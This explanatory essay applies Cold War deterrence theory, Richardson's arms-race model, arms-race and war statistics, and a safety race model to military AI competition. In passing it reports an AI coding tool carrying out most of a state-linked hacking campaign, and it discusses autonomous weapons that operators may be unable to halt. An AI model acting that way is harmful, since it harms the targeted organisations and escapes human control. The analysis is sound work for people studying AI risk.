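# Deterrence, Alliances and Weapons Development as Tools for Judging the Risks of an AI Arms Race

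## Cold War concepts and military uses of AI

An arms race is an unusually fast build-up of military power by rival states, each reacting to the other. Since the mid-2010s, many analysts have used the term for the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and field it for military advantage. Journalists also use "AI race" for the competition among companies that build general-purpose models. This commercial competition matters for war and peace when it alters military power, threatens a rival's means of deterring attack, or draws states into blocs.

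Most of the vocabulary for judging the danger of an AI arms race comes from the Cold War, the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. Strategists then were trying to work out how two hostile nuclear powers could avoid fighting each other. Scholars disagree about how much of the strategists' thinking applies to AI, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the terms originally meant.

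### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to be worse off if it goes ahead. The standard account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army strong enough to take a hill needs no cooperation from the defenders, but a threat works only if the people threatened decide to comply. Whoever makes the threat therefore has to know what those people treasure and fear, and the people threatened have to know which behaviour will bring the harm and which will avert it.

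In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) condenses Schelling's requirements for deterrence before applying them to AI. The deterring state must communicate its threat clearly, and the threat must change what the adversary expects to gain and lose. The threat must also be credible, which depends on how strongly the adversary believes the state will carry it out. A state can raise its credibility by sending signals that are hard to fake. Finally, the adversary must believe that it will escape the punishment if it complies.

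Deterrence requires an assurance as well as a threat, but people tend to forget the assurance. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only when it comes with an unspoken promise not to shoot someone who stops. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a stronger reason to strike, and to strike soon.

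Deterrence does not require superiority. Western governments stayed out when Soviet troops put down the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that, although these governments did not think the Soviet Union was stronger than the West, they thought it was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary was not worth the risk.

Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation for an act, even a successful one, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains that NATO relied on both to prevent a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and that both depended heavily on American nuclear weapons because NATO had fewer ground troops than the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Some classic theorists held that denial is more persuasive. Their reason, according to *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, was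 that an attacker can see the forces in its way but has to guess whether the defender intends to retaliate. This argument is weaker for AI, because nobody can judge the quality of a drone's software from a satellite photograph.

The political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished general deterrence, the day-to-day discouragement of an attack that nobody is about to launch, from immediate deterrence, the attempt to stop a particular attack that an opponent is close to making. The historian Lawrence Freedman describes how Europe moved from immediate to general deterrence. Berlin was a dangerous flashpoint until the Wall went up in August 1961 and East-West agreements followed at the end of the decade. After that, both alliances kept up routine preparations for war, but their leaders lost any sense of urgency about it. Immediate deterrence is usually harder, because an opponent on the brink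 of acting often fears the consequences of holding back. According to *What Deters and Why*, the Soviet leaders who invaded Afghanistan in 1979 played down the risks of invasion because they were obsessed with the risk of losing a client state.

Compellence is Schelling's word for a threat meant to make someone do something or stop doing it. The Western garrison in West Berlin was a deterrent, because it stayed in place and its position made clear what it would resist. If it had marched into East Berlin to push Soviet forces back, nobody could have told where it meant to stop. In the Cuban crisis of 1962, the United States made a compellent demand that the Soviet Union remove missiles already in Cuba. Such demands need a deadline and a believable promise that the pressure will end. Biddle cites a review of five studies by Alexander Downes, who concluded that compellence succeeds only about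 35 percent of the time. A success rate for deterrence is much harder to establish, because when no attack comes, the threat may have worked or the enemy may never have planned to attack.

### Arms races, stability and alliances

In the 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and the United States built quickly to close gaps that did not exist. The episode is a fair example of an arms race, and it shows that a country in one may be reacting to an imaginary lead.

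A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival less safe, even though neither wants war. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. American planners thought these might weaken their retaliation, so they fitted several warheads to each missile to get past them. Deterrent measures can also make a rival less safe, and *What Deters and Why* warns that they can set off a cycle of military moves that ends in the war they were supposed to prevent.

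American planners wanted to protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. From 1960 on, submarines were the surest form of this capability, since a Soviet strike on American airfields and missile silos would have left them untouched. Once each superpower could destroy the other in a second strike, the two were in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD). As Biddle describes it, a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States would bring an American one on the Soviet Union, and vice versa.

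"Stability" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference matters.

- Crisis stability is the absence of strong incentives to strike first during a confrontation. It was poor in the 1950s, when each side kept its bombers on known airfields and had reason to launch them before it lost them. Hidden submarines improved it.
- Arms-race stability is the absence of strong incentives to build more or newer weapons in peacetime. The treaty of 1972 that limited missile defences served it, because a country facing a thin shield has less need of extra missiles.

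Crisis stability can exist without arms race stability. In the 1970s and 1980s, neither superpower could hope to disarm the other with a surprise attack, but both kept adding warheads.

Outside the nuclear field, deterrence depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted in *What Deters and Why*, argued that conventional deterrence is likely to fail when an attacker can manage a blitzkrieg, and often holds when the attacker faces a long war of attrition. This is why NATO worried about Soviet tank armies.

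An alliance is a commitment between states to support each other in war. Freedman traces NATO's deterrent effect at its founding to the American commitment to Western Europe, without which the Europeans would have had to find other ways to resist Soviet pressure. Strategists call a threat to fight for an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons, extended deterrence, and it is the hardest part of deterrence theory to make credible. Schelling, in a passage that Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reprints, observed that no one doubted that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. An American president would have had to put American cities at risk for Paris or Bonn, so governments worked to make their commitments believable. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Taiwan, then usually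 called Formosa. Schelling thought that the resolution not only announced an American obligation but enlarged it, by publicly staking American prestige. Allies also fear being left alone in a war or being dragged into one.

### What military AI covers

Lonergan adopts Michael Horowitz's description of AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to the nuclear bomb, because armed forces build it into many other systems. She sorts its current and near-term military uses into four groups, at least three of which already have systems in service.

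She lists intelligence collection and analysis first. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, the Indian Army used a model that held 26 years of recorded Pakistani radio and radar emissions. It matched each piece of equipment to the unit responsible for it and to the places where that unit had used it before.

The American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the best-documented case of AI decision support. Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), it now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals; marks possible targets, friendly forces and no-strike zones on a display; and proposes which aircraft or munition to assign to each target. The head of the agency then in charge of it claimed that it could produce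 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. With Maven, about 20 people in one army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. These figures don't measure how many recommendations were right.

American forces used Maven in their strikes on Iran in 2026. In *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Yet the boundary between analysis and decision is shifting. The same agency head said that from June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", a remark that SoylentNews (2026) reposted from the Tom's Hardware article. Adoption has also been quick. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) takes its figure from a Pentagon official's count for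 September. Tom's Hardware had reported some 20,000 active users in March, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

Lonergan's weapons category includes drones and, potentially, nuclear forces and their command networks. In 2024, Ukraine developed attack drones that steer themselves when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Lonergan, writing in November 2025, treats autonomous manoeuvre and evasion on the battlefield as capabilities that drones have already demonstrated. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, of which Tom's Hardware reports that $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft and $1.2 billion for supporting software. There is less public evidence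 about AI in nuclear command. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of intent, and neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping to it.

AI is also used in cyber operations, for both attack and defence. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and that the software had carried out most of the operation.

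Lonergan finds features of AI that make deterrence harder to reason about in all these uses. Nobody knows how fast the technology will improve or where it will be most useful in war. The models are opaque even to the engineers who build them, and the private firms that develop them may have interests that differ from the government's. Maven, for example, used Anthropic's model Claude, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the model's safeguards. A federal judge later blocked the designation.

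Lonergan also distinguishes between two meanings of "AI and deterrence" that are often confused. Deterring AI means discouraging a rival from developing or using it. Deterring *with* AI means using it to make one's own threats more effective, whether or not those threats concern AI. She thinks development is harder to deter than use, because a state would have to name the forbidden capability in advance and recognise when a rival was close to it. Specific uses in specific situations seem easier to deter. This would reverse the usual view that general deterrence is easier than immediate deterrence. Lonergan cites cyberspace as a precedent, since great powers have failed to discourage one another from building and using malicious software in general but have had more success deterring particular attacks.

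### Applying the concepts to a disputed island

An AI arms race poses three risks. A state that falls behind may lose a war or have to concede without fighting. The race may cause a war that neither side wanted. The technology may also fail, through an accident or because its operators lose control of it. Precautions against one risk can worsen another. For example, a government that fears defeat may deploy a system early and discover its faults only once it is in use.

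Suppose that state A holds a small island that state B claims. A has a nuclear-armed ally and stations several hundred drones on the island. The drones can find and attack ships without an operator approving each strike.

If A uses its drones to deter B from attempting a landing, it is using AI for deterrence by denial, which depends on B believing that the drones would stop the landing. To convince B, A would have to show what the drones can do, but a demonstration would help B prepare countermeasures. A also has to say what it forbids, which is easy for a landing but harder for a flotilla of fishing boats with soldiers aboard. If B responds by threatening to retaliate if A switches the drones to autonomous mode, B is trying to deter A from using AI, but it will struggle to tell from outside which mode the drones are in.

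Autonomy can make A's threat more credible but its assurances less so. If the drones fire without waiting for an order, B cannot count on A's leaders losing their nerve. But B's captains also need to know that turning back will save them. Lonergan worries that a state that delegates the decision to machines may be unable to halt them, and that an adversary's doubt about this could be enough to ruin the assurance. Schelling wrote that the threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", so B would have to destroy the fleet or put pressure on the government that owns it. B might also be willing to shoot down a drone where it would hesitate to kill a crew. If B had placed its own drones around the island first, A would face the harder task of compelling B to withdraw them.

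A's ally has a different problem, similar to the one the United States faced over Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Chinese Nationalist troops held in the 1950s. Schelling thought that the troops' presence made the Nationalist commitment clear, since they could hardly leave under fire. The American commitment was less persuasive because it depended on whether an attack on Quemoy was the prelude to one on Taiwan. Similarly, A's ally would have to decide whether the loss of forty drones counts as an attack on A, and B would have to guess what the ally would decide.

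To B, the same drone fleet may look like a means of closing its harbours, which is the security dilemma. If B then buys drones and A buys more, an analyst still has to find out whether B was reacting to A or would have bought them anyway. Crisis stability depends on details such as basing. A fleet that flies from two hangars and relies on one control station tempts an enemy to strike first, while a dispersed fleet does not. Second-strike capability is relevant only if the drones, or the sensors that guide them, can also track the submarines that carry B's nuclear missiles. A dispute over an island then becomes a threat to B's nuclear deterrent.

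None of this shows how often a drone will mistake a ferry for a landing craft. To estimate that, A needs results from tests in those waters, in bad weather and with civilian traffic nearby. It also needs a clear record of who can call the drones back.

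## How rivals drive each other to build weapons

If state B buys drones after state A stations a fleet at a disputed island, B may be reacting to A, or it may have ordered the drones years earlier or want them for a war with someone else. How far a build-up goes depends on how strongly the rivals react to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, began to put this idea into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which facts an analyst needs before calling a build-up a race.

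### Richardson's equations

Let x be A's level of arms and y be B's. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes the model as two equations for how these levels change over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the equation for A, dx/dt is the rate at which A's arsenal grows. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so a nervous country has a large k. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue. Arms cost money and wear down public patience, so the more A already has, the harder it is to add to them. The constant g stands for A's grievances and anything else that would make A build weapons even if B had none. It can be negative if A feels friendly towards B. In the equation for B, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

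A stops adding arms when ky − ax + g = 0, which means x = (ky + g)/a. Each extra unit in B's arsenal therefore ends up adding k/a units to A's, and by the same reasoning, each extra unit in A's arsenal adds l/b units to B's. Suppose B acquires one more unit for reasons unrelated to A's arsenal. A adds k/a units, B responds with (k/a) × (l/b), and every further round trip multiplies the response by kl/ab. The responses die away if ab is greater than kl, but each is larger than the one before if kl is greater than ab.

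The standard method for linear equations gives the same condition. The solutions are combinations of exponentials whose growth rates, λ, satisfy λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two roots are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. When ab exceeds kl, both roots are negative and the arsenals settle at fixed levels, with A's at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). When kl exceeds ab, one root is positive and nothing in the model stops the growth.

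Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, with a = b = 0.2 and g = h = 1. If k = l = 0.1, then ab is 0.04 and kl is 0.01, and each country settles at 0.3/0.03 = 10 units of arms. If each reacts more strongly to the other's arms, with k = l = 0.3, then kl is 0.09, which is larger than ab, and their arms grow without limit.

| Years | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.1 | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.3 |
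|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

The condition depends on the product kl, so one calm country can hold back a nervous one. If A has a k of 0.3 but B keeps an l of 0.1, kl is 0.03 and the race ends with A at 50 units and B at 30. "Stable" here means only that the arsenals eventually stop growing. As Smith points out, this differs from strategic stability, and crisis stability can be poor even when arsenals have stopped growing.

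Adding a third country can make a stable arms race unstable. Suppose that three states each have a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 and react to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.15. Any two of them would settle down, since 0.04 (0.2 squared) is greater than 0.0225 (0.15 squared). With all three, the race escalates because each state reacts to its two rivals with a combined coefficient of 0.30, which exceeds its fatigue coefficient. An analyst who leaves Russia out of a model of the United States and China could therefore wrongly predict stability.

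Goodwill also affects the outcome. If the two nervous countries have g = h = −1, their arsenals balance at 10 units each, but the balance is unstable. If they start with 11 units each, they enter an arms race, and if they start with 9, they disarm. Richardson thought that Europe had been near such a point in 1907 and 1908, and that slightly less arming might have prevented the First World War, though few historians would accept that.

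Richardson's evidence was the military spending of the two European alliances, which grew roughly exponentially between 1908 and 1914, as the unstable case of his model requires. But as Smith explains, spending can also grow exponentially when neither country is reacting to the other, because each has a powerful arms industry or because both are responding to a third country. Later researchers estimated the model's equations directly to measure the effect of one country's arms on the other's, and most surveys of their work find little evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan appeared to have one from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both went nuclear.

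The model is still useful for distinguishing k from g. Richardson himself made modest claims for it, saying that it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He also never specified what x and y measure. They could be budgets, warships, missile accuracy or hostility, and the choice is even harder for AI. AI may also have increasing returns, meaning that the leader's advantage makes its next advance cheaper. Smith reports an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach breaks down for such technologies. There may then be several resting points, and the weaker side may turn to other weapons instead of matching the leader.

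### Whether building provokes or deters

Edward Grey, British foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the war that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war". A Roman maxim tells anyone who wants peace to prepare for war. Political scientists have developed these ideas into the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the spiral model, a state's rival is mainly afraid. It sees the state's defensive preparations as a threat and arms in reply, which seems to confirm that the rival was hostile all along. In the deterrence model, the rival is mainly ambitious and looks for weakness, so restraint invites it to attack.

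In Richardson's terms, B has a large l and a small h under the spiral model, and the reverse under the deterrence model. The two models imply incompatible policies. If B arms mostly out of fear, A can reduce B's arming by building less, but if B arms mostly out of ambition, cuts save A money and leave it exposed.

The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, but arming in a security dilemma is not necessarily a mistake. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that a state can be right to arm even when it knows that its rival will respond, and that in other cases it would do better to hold back or negotiate. Arming becomes a problem when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. Germany developed chemical weapons during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and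 neither army gained much.

While both sides are building weapons, the deterrence and spiral models predict the same spending figures. A rival's response to restraint is much better evidence of which model applies. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, and within a few years the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own programme, which fits the deterrence model. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later, as the spiral model would predict. The Soviet Union was also close to collapse by then, so its response is only limited evidence for that model. Still, the two cases suggest that neither model is true of all states, or even of one state at all times.

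The weapons a rival chooses are another clue to whether it is arming out of fear. A frightened B would buy shelters and air defences before landing ships. This clue is weak for AI, since the same software can guide a drone to defend a harbour or attack one. Whether AI favours attackers is also disputed. Records of what B's leaders said to each other would be the best evidence, but these tend to come out decades later.

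### The bomber and missile gaps

States react to what they think their rivals have. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past the stand more than once. American intelligence later projected that the Soviet Union might have up to 800 long-range bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200. By then the United States had sped up production of its own B-52 bomber, of which it built 744.

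The overestimate was proportionally larger in the missile gap. In 1958 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they cut their estimate of deployed launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number seems to have been four. The United States already had dozens, and later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw most of that build-up, said in 1967 that America would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

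The stable example from Richardson's model shows how an error of this kind spreads. Both countries settled at 10 units. Suppose that A now believes, permanently and wrongly, that B has 10 more units than it really has. A raises its own arsenal to 16.7, and B, which sees A's arsenal accurately, responds by raising its own to 13.3. A's error has therefore added 10 real units to the two arsenals combined, a third of them B's. In the unstable case, the same error makes the race run faster from the start.

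Satellites ended the missile gap because missile sites are large and don't move. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". An air force can transform a drone overnight by installing new software, which no satellite can see, and a model that took months to train can be copied very quickly. Even with full access to a system, researchers often misjudge what it can do. Rendall and colleagues add that one side may enter a confrontation unaware that hackers have already compromised its systems. They worry that two governments could each expect to win, and fight a war that better information would have prevented.

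CEPA, a research institute in Washington, lists military systems in service, research spending, manufacturing capacity and business adoption as possible measures of who is ahead. It finds that the results are mixed but point to an American lead, and it warns that carefully selected statistics can support almost any story. An official who wants a bigger budget can therefore find some measure on which their country is behind. The difficulty of counting also makes it hard to verify any agreed limit.

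### Whether military AI competition is an arms race

"There is no AI arms race", the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Part of his case is that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. The rest depends on a definition that he takes from Michael Wallace, a political scientist whose 1979 study of arms races and war also started a long statistical quarrel. For Wallace, an arms race has these features:

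- The rivals have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their military spending grows at an abnormal rate at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in a race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25.
- The military competition itself causes the growth, and domestic forces do not.

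Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the condition about comparable and interdependent rivals, but he thought that military AI clearly failed the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American defence budget for fiscal 2020 included $5 billion for AI-related research and development, about 0.7 percent of the total of more than $700 billion. Private companies were investing far more, but mostly not in weapons.

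His argument on money is weaker now. The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026, almost 2.7 times the estimate for 2020, or about 18 percent growth a year before adjusting for inflation. That would be well inside Wallace's range for a race. But the comparison is rough. The 2020 estimate covered research on AI, while most of the 2026 sum is for unmanned aircraft, including the airframes, so some of the apparent growth comes from counting different things.

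Wallace's threshold also applies to military spending as a whole, and $13.4 billion is less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's request. China's announced defence budget has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, which is above his normal range but below his threshold. The Trump administration's defence request for fiscal 2026 was about 13 percent larger than the previous year's budget, but one year doesn't establish a pattern. The increase also depended on a one-off spending bill, and most of the money had nothing to do with AI.

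Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what China spends on military AI. *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by the Indian Express, reports that some researchers think the amount is comparable to American spending. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, but nobody can calculate a growth rate without annual figures.

Weapons programmes look more like a race than budgets do. The Indian Express describes Chinese work on systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input, and Russian Lancet drones that circle and pick their own targets. In 2014 the Russian military set a goal of making 30 percent of its combat power autonomous by 2025. India, Israel and Iran are investing as well. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who compares AI to electricity, objects that "we don't talk about an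 electricity arms race". He is right about AI in general, but the term fits autonomous weapons better, because an air force can order self-flying combat aircraft in batches and a rival can try to match them.

The cause of the growth is the hardest part of Wallace's definition to test. American officials talk as though they are racing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins", a view that shaped the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. But Lawfare notes that members of Congress and company executives often invoke the race with China as a reason to regulate American AI firms lightly. Talk of a race can therefore serve domestic purposes, and Wallace's definition excludes growth caused by domestic forces.

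Even in 2021 Scharre saw danger in the situation. He thought "security dilemma" described it better than "arms race", and he worried most about competition in speed. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel compelled to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Biologists use "arms race" for this kind of process, in which predators and prey both become faster and neither gains on the other. Such a race may not show up in a defence budget, because removing a human approval step costs almost nothing.

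### The Beijing parade and the Ohio factory

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several models of drone that could fly into battle on their own alongside fighter jets. According to three American defence and intelligence officials in The Indian Express, the Pentagon concluded that its own programme for such aircraft was behind China's, and officials pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began producing a similar drone, the Fury, in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap.

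The Chinese parade cannot explain the Fury or the factory that makes it, because both were planned beforehand. The US Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop the Fury as a combat drone in April 2024, and Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade. American production began six months after the parade, which looks like the reaction to a rival that Richardson's k measures, but the parade may explain only why production started three months ahead of schedule.

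The older plans may have been a reaction to China, since the Pentagon has for years justified combat drones by pointing to Chinese air power. China could likewise point to American drones. American companies were flying experimental drones of this type by 2019, and the aircraft on show in Beijing must have taken years to develop. China's interest also goes back years, since a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together at an air show in Zhuhai in 2016. If each side is reacting to what the other was doing five years ago, looking at who moved last will not show who provoked whom.

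Both countries are also watching the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones eventually became more lethal than artillery. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition because they show what works and spread it to other armed forces. This is the third-country problem from Richardson's data. Washington and Beijing could both buy more drones every year because of what they learn from Ukraine, which would look like a race between them.

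The claims of a gap also deserve some caution, because the officials who described it did so anonymously and Anduril profits if the Pentagon believes it exists. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has said that the United States, China and Russia are all building AI weapons for "mutually assured destruction". A parade also doesn't reveal how many weapons a country has, as the air display of 1955 showed. The Beijing drones could have been a handful of prototypes or the first of hundreds.

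Changes in the orders would be better evidence of reaction. If the Air Force increased its planned purchase of Furies after September 2025, and internal documents show that the Chinese drones were the reason, the case for k would be strong. If it kept the same number and received them slightly sooner, the parade mattered little. Nioutsikos recommends a similar approach to arms races in general, in which researchers use spending data to find periods when both rivals were building and then study those periods closely for evidence of motive. Until somebody does this for combat drones, the fair reading is that the parade hastened a programme that would have gone ahead without it.

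### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson noticed that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. Wallace's 1979 study seemed to show a far stronger connection between arms races and war. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers, fitted a curve to each side's military spending, and multiplied the two growth rates just before the dispute to get an index of arms racing. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with a high index, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

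Critics soon found faults in both Wallace's index and his cases. Because the index multiplies the two countries' growth rates, a build-up by mainly one country can score as high as a race between both, since 30 percent times 4 percent gives the same product as 10 percent times 12 percent. Nobody else could reproduce the index. Wallace also split large wars into pairs of opponents, so a war between two powers and three others counted as six cases. Most of his support came from the two world wars, split in this way.

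Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, re-examined serious disputes among major powers between 1816 and 1970. He did not split the disputes into pairs of countries, and he counted an arms race only if both sides' spending grew faster than a set threshold. In one tabulation, 3 of 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of 73 that did not. With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. Michael Horn, using another index, found that 9 of 15 six-year races and 6 of 13 twelve-year races ended in war. The results vary so much with the choice of measure that it is hard to draw conclusions from them.

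In 1997, Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by testing Diehl's and Horn's measures on several sets of disputes. She found a positive, statistically significant link between arming and war in every set, and the link remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. The table compares one of her tests with the earlier counts.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
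|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's test, 31 of the 257 disputes became wars. Of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with about 6 expected if arms races made no difference. This association is real but much weaker than the one Wallace reported. Nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without a war, and more than half of the wars had no race before them.

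All these studies are biased towards the spiral model because they begin with disputes, which leaves out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified this as the reason earlier work could not separate the escalating effects of arms races from the deterrent ones, and it started from periods of rivalry instead. An invented example shows how much the starting point could matter. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race, 20 have a dispute and 5 fight a war, while another 100 pairs do not race, 60 have a dispute and 6 fight a war. Racing looks dangerous if only the pairs with disputes are counted, since 25 percent of those that raced went to war, against 10 percent of those that did not. If all pairs are counted, the figures are 5 percent for those that raced and 6 percent for those that did not.

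Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, say, a quarrel over territory led two states both to arm and to fight, because stopping the buildup would then leave war just as likely. Sample's later work suggests that nuclear weapons may weaken the link, which is a reason to be careful about applying figures from the age of battleships to the United States and China.

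A more basic limitation for AI is that the studies measured arms races by the growth of total military spending, of which AI is a small part. If the Pentagon doubled its $13.4 billion for AI in one year, its whole budget would grow by less than 2 percent. Two states could rebuild their armed forces around autonomous weapons, each in fear of the other, without it counting as an arms race by these measures.

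## How haste weakens testing and control

An arms race can do harm even if it never leads to war, because each side may put weapons into service before it knows how they fail. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022) note that during the Second World War the United States moved rapidly from biplanes to jets, and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. They also cite Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expect AI to be most dangerous just after it makes a new military task possible. Errors are likely in this "break-in period" and should become rarer as people gain experience with the system.

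State A, which stationed drones on the disputed island, might want to spend the winter testing them among ferries and fishing boats. If it expects State B to have its own drones on the water by spring, it may skip the tests and risk fielding an unreliable fleet, even if nobody in its government wants one.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this pressure into a model. They were thinking of teams that race to build the first very powerful AI, but they say that it also fits other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage. It works like this:

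1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill decides the race, and a small µ means that a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 1 (every precaution) to 0 (none).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

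A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level s, a team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. A project succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth e more to a team when it is the team's own, so winning instead of losing is worth se. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

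If A has a capability of 0.8 and B has 0.6, A scores 0.3, B scores 0.1, and A wins with a 50 percent chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. A then chooses 0.4 and B 0.3, and A wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, B can win only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below A's. Once A has cut its safety to 0.2, B would have to give up every precaution just to draw level, and it would gain nothing because disaster would then be certain. A therefore stops at 0.2 and wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster. A would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, so neither team gained anything by cutting safety.

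Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

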